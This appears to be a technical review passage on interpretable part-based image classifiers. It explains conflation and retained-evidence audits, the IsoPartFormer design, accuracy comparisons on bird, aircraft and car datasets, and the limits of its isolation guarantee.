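Cross-part conflation is the share of a region's evidence that changes when the rest of the image is removed. Retained evidence is the share that remains when the region itself is removed. Suppose a classifier's evidence is 5 for a bird's head and 3 for its wing. The head's evidence falls to 4 when only the head is visible, and the wing's falls to 1 when only the wing is visible, so the conflation is $(1+2)/8 = 37.5\%$. If the head's evidence is 3.5 after the head is greyed out, and the wing's is 2.5 after the wing is greyed out, the retained evidence is $6/8 = 75\%$. The two ratios need not add to 100%, because the head and the rest of the bird can carry the same information.

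The table shows results on the bird dataset CUB, and the last two columns use the mean colour as the fill. Zhu and colleagues' method builds its part prototypes from the features of a pretrained transformer. Sum-of-Parts (SOP; You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) learns groups of features, encodes each group separately and adds up their scores.

| Method | Accuracy, original | Isolated, same weights | Isolated, retrained | Conflation | Retained evidence |
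|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 33.9% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 | 20.7% | 85.6% |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 1.7% | 11.6% |

With unchanged weights, isolation costs PDiscoFormer and Zhu and colleagues' method 33 points each, ProtoPNet 40, ProtoPFormer 48 and ProtoViT 82, which leaves ProtoViT close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. (The audit runs ProtoPNet on a small transformer, CaiT-XXS, instead of its original convolutional network.)

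These drops overstate how much the designs depend on the leak, because the networks had never processed isolated regions. Retraining helps separate the effect of missing evidence from the effect of unfamiliar input. After retraining, PDiscoFormer is within four points of its original accuracy on CUB and exceeds it on the aircraft and car datasets. It evidently used information from outside its parts but mostly did not depend on it. The three methods on the small transformer stay 29 to 67 points below their original accuracy on CUB after retraining.

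ProtoViT's near-total collapse is partly due to its very small regions, not only to lost context. When Tomczyk and colleagues used larger regions, it recovered to 44.8%. Its subtraction of the class token may also contribute, because when the model sees only the region, that token summarises a small patch of feathers instead of the whole bird.

### Evidence that remains after masking

For the parts pictured in *Keeping Parts Honest*, existing models kept 75% to 95% of the evidence after the part was replaced with the mean colour. Over 200 test images, the part-based and prototype-based methods kept between 66% and 86% on average. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that this evidence comes largely from the rest of the image.

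That conclusion needs a control, because a score can stay the same after masking without any leak. If a classifier gave the head an evidence score of 5 for every image, its conflation would be zero and its retained evidence 100%. ProtoViT's figures look somewhat like this, since its scores hardly change when either the part or everything else is removed. A large constant component in its similarities could explain some of that.

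The best control is a version of the paper's own classifier, IsoPartFormer, with full attention between its parts. It retained 86.0% of its evidence and had a conflation of 20.4%, compared with 5.9% and no conflation for the isolated version. Both use the same parts and scoring formula, so attention must account for most of the difference. The other methods have no such control, so their exact percentages are less certain than the drop in accuracy. Conflation also depends on the fill, with PDiscoFormer's falling from 42.8% to 21.0% when blur replaces the mean colour.

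Independent measurements also show strong leakage between parts. In their study of metonymy, Aniraj and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict attributes such as beak shape from the features of a single part. They defined part specificity as the average precision with the correct part minus the average precision with the other parts. If wing features predict beak shape almost as well as beak features, specificity is close to zero. For DINOv3, a transformer trained on images without labels, specificity on CUB was 0.019 when attention covered the whole image and 0.070 when they isolated each part. On the face photographs of CelebA, isolating the parts raised it from 0.036 to 0.266.

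Isolation does not raise specificity on CUB much higher because the colours of a bird's head and wing are correlated in nature, so one part predicts the other without any leak inside the network. Comparing the same backbone with and without isolation accounts for this correlation. The gain depends on the backbone, and MAE improved only from 0.033 to 0.040 on CUB.

The same study examined chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the affected tissue. With a transformer trained on X-rays, the region that best predicted a finding overlapped the correct outline in 53% of cases without isolation and 62% with it, averaged over ten findings. For a collapsed lung, the share rose from 40% to 90%, but these figures probably come from only about ten images, because all six results reported for this finding are multiples of ten percentage points.

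### IsoPartFormer

Tomczyk and colleagues designed IsoPartFormer so that the audit finds no leak between parts. It processes a photograph as follows:

1. Separate the object from the background, crop the image to the object, and divide the object into six parts that are meant to cover the same anatomy in every image.
2. Give each part its own copy of the class and register tokens, shift its position embeddings so that the part lies at the centre of the grid, and pass it through the transformer alone. The average of its final patch tokens is the part's vector $f_k$.
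3. For each of the 15 pairs of parts, join the tokens that the two parts had before the last few blocks, and pass them through those blocks together. Their average is the pair's vector $f_{uv}$.
4. Compare every vector with a learned prototype for each class, and add up the results.

No one labels the parts. A separate training stage learns them from class labels and the features of a frozen transformer. It also divides the parts into 16 smaller sub-parts, which improves the agreement of the finest segmentation with annotated bird anatomy. The logit of class *c* is

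$$z_c = \sum_k s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k,P_{ck})-1\big) + \sum_{(u,v)}\frac{s'}{|\mathcal E|}\big(\cos(f_{uv},Q_{c,uv})-1\big)$$

where *P* and *Q* are the prototypes, $w_k$ is the share of the object's patches that belong to part *k*, $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of pairs, and $s$ and $s'$ are learned scales. (The formula omits a normalisation of the vectors.)

A cosine is never above 1, so no term is ever positive, and a perfect match contributes zero. The raw terms would make every part appear to count against every class, so the explanation subtracts from each term its average over the three next-best classes. Suppose that the head covers 0.4 of a bird, that *s* is 20, and that the head's cosine is 0.9 for the predicted species and 0.8 on average for its three rivals. The terms are $20\times0.4\times(-0.1) = -0.8$ and $20\times0.4\times(-0.2) = -1.6$, so the head contributes +0.8 to the predicted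 species' margin over the average of its rivals. The contributions of all the parts add up exactly to this margin.

The pair terms capture evidence that no single part contains. Suppose the correct score is 1 if two features are both present, and 0 otherwise. If a model adds up one term per feature, its scores for "both" and "neither" must have the same total as its scores for the two single features. The correct totals are 1 and 0, so the model must be wrong by at least a quarter on average over the four cases. Adding a term that depends on the pair removes this error. You et al. prove a general lower bound of this kind on the error of networks that attribute to single features. Networks that use groups of features can avoid it. HiT is less restricted than a plain sum, because its patches can change one another's attention weights.

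On CUB, adding the pairs raised accuracy by 0.8 points overall and by 2.9 points on the quarter of images with the most ambiguous parts. But a pair term measures more than the interaction, because it averages the tokens of both parts. A distinctive head can raise all five pair terms that include it, and training encourages this duplication by requiring every term to predict the class on its own. A large head–wing term may therefore mean only that the head was easy to recognise.

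### Accuracy and the effect of removing a part

The main model uses ViT-g/14, a transformer with 40 blocks, compared with 12 in the Base model. It starts from DINOv2 weights, with the last four blocks fine-tuned, and takes images of 448 × 448 pixels. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same design under full attention.

| Backbone | Attention | CUB | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
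| ViT-B | full | 92.2 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| ViT-B | isolated parts | 90.7 | 90.3 | 92.8 |
| ViT-g | full | 92.6 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| ViT-g | isolated parts | 91.9 | 91.5 | 93.3 |

Isolation lowers IsoPartFormer's accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points, at most about half of HiT's loss on ImageNet. The two losses are not strictly comparable, since IsoPartFormer builds on much stronger pretrained features and has no reported results on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Because of those stronger features, its lead on CUB (90.7% with ViT-B, against 79.0% for HiT-B) does not show how much the change from patches to parts contributed.

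*Keeping Parts Honest* reports that IsoPartFormer has the highest mean accuracy of the interpretable classifiers over 11 datasets, at 94.3%. That ranking depends on the larger backbone. With ViT-B, its mean is 93.0%, below the 93.7% of Zhu and colleagues' original method at the same size. Some of the other baselines look weak. SOP, for example, reaches only 14.6% on cars before retraining and 64.2% after.

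The extra accuracy also takes extra computation. Each part belongs to five pairs, so with ViT-g every patch of the object passes through $40+5\times4 = 60$ blocks. Finding the parts takes further computation.

Tomczyk and colleagues removed parts from 200 CUB images and compared the actual effects with the contributions each model had assigned to those parts. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the other methods. Part size could account for some of IsoPartFormer's agreement, because size enters the formula through $w_k$ and removing a large part usually does more damage. But size cannot explain most of it, because the same design fine-tuned with full attention scored only 0.31 in an ablation where the full model scored 0.90.

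The advantage is smaller in the erasure tests. Removing parts in the order of IsoPartFormer's contributions improved the deletion score by 15.7 points over a random order, compared with 12.0 for PDiscoFormer. These tests use different regions for each method, so they do not compare rankings of the same parts.

Low leakage does not guarantee a high rank correlation. SOP's conflation was under 3% with every fill, but its rank correlation was 0.04, the lowest of all. Its groups differ from image to image and may contain overlapping evidence, so removing one might change little.

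A swap test provides more direct evidence for IsoPartFormer. Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part with the same part from an image of another class. On the fine-grained datasets, that part's term then pointed to the new class in 57% to 80% of cases and to the original class in at most 0.5%. The contributions also pass the randomisation test, as their correlation with the original contributions falls to zero.

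### How far the guarantee reaches

*Keeping Parts Honest* states that every term depends only on the patches the explanation assigns it to. This is true of the vectors $f_k$ once the parts are fixed, but not quite true of the whole computation.

The weight $w_k$ is the part's share of the visible object. If a branch hides half of the bird but leaves the head clear, the head's share rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and its contribution from +0.8 to +1.6, although no pixel of the head has changed. Removing a part and recomputing the shares also rescales the shares of all the other parts, much as removing a patch from HiT redistributes attention. The reported conflation can therefore be exactly zero only if the test keeps the original shares when it hides the rest of the bird, or leaves the shares out of the evidence. In the swap test, the terms of the other parts changed by up to 0.044, which is small,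 but under a strict guarantee they would not change at all.

Cropping also lets context affect a region. The network enlarges the object to fill the frame, so the same head covers fewer pixels if the bird has a long tail.

The boundaries of the parts also depend on context. A transformer needs the whole image to assign patches to parts such as "head" and "wing", and this stage is trained with class labels. The outline of a part can therefore carry information about the rest of the image. Even when each part is encoded in isolation, the number and arrangement of its tokens pass that outline on to the classifier. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme form of this problem in earlier models that learn to select regions and classify from them together. The selecting network can encode the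 class in the shape of the mask, which lets the classifier predict the class with little use of the content of the selected patches.

IsoPartFormer is less exposed to this, since it learns its parts in a separate stage and penalises fragmented and missing parts. One could measure what remains by keeping the outlines found on the intact photograph, filling every part with grey and testing accuracy. Any accuracy well above chance would come from the outlines and shares alone. Some of it would be legitimate, because the shape of a beak is real evidence for a species, but an auditor would want to know how much of a part's contribution comes from its shape rather than its colours and markings.

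### Parts instead of patches

Isolation becomes easier as the regions grow, because each region keeps more of its own context. In the 2025 study by Aniraj and colleagues, the iFAM classifier receives a single region covering the whole foreground. It reached 84.3% on ImageNet, against 84.6% for an ordinary DINOv2 model of the same size. Its accuracy fell by only 2.4 points when random backgrounds replaced backgrounds of the right class, while the ordinary model's fell by 6.0. This is useful protection against a classifier that recognises cows by the pasture around them. But a single region doesn't show which part of the cow mattered, and a map whose one region covered the whole image would be perfectly region-faithful without explaining the prediction.

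IsoPartFormer uses six parts as a compromise. A part such as a head is large enough to contain a complete beak and eye, which HiT has to assemble from separate patches. A part also means roughly the same thing in every photograph, so IsoPartFormer can show a head next to the most similar heads from its training images, and a developer can check whether the model relies on heads in general. Patch 137 has no consistent meaning, because it may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next.

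It is less clear how much this helps people. In a pilot study, 33 participants correctly predicted the model's decision in 51.5% of trials with IsoPartFormer's explanations and in 46.5% with ProtoViT's. ProtoViT does almost as well even though its accuracy drops sharply in the audit.

The drawback is less spatial detail. If IsoPartFormer attributes a prediction to the head of a sparrow, its sum does not show whether the crown, the eye stripe or the beak mattered. HiT can separate these if they fall into different squares. Parts also suit birds, which share an anatomy, better than street scenes, which do not divide into the same six parts every time. On crops of everyday objects from the PASCAL dataset, IsoPartFormer was 3.2 points less accurate than the best method with full attention. It also discards the background, so it cannot show that a classifier would have used the pasture.

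An auditor could recover some of the lost detail by perturbing patches within a part. For example, they could drop the head's patches one at a time, keep the outlines and shares fixed, and recompute only the head and its five pairs. The other five parts and ten pairs would stay the same, so any change in the score would have to come through the head.
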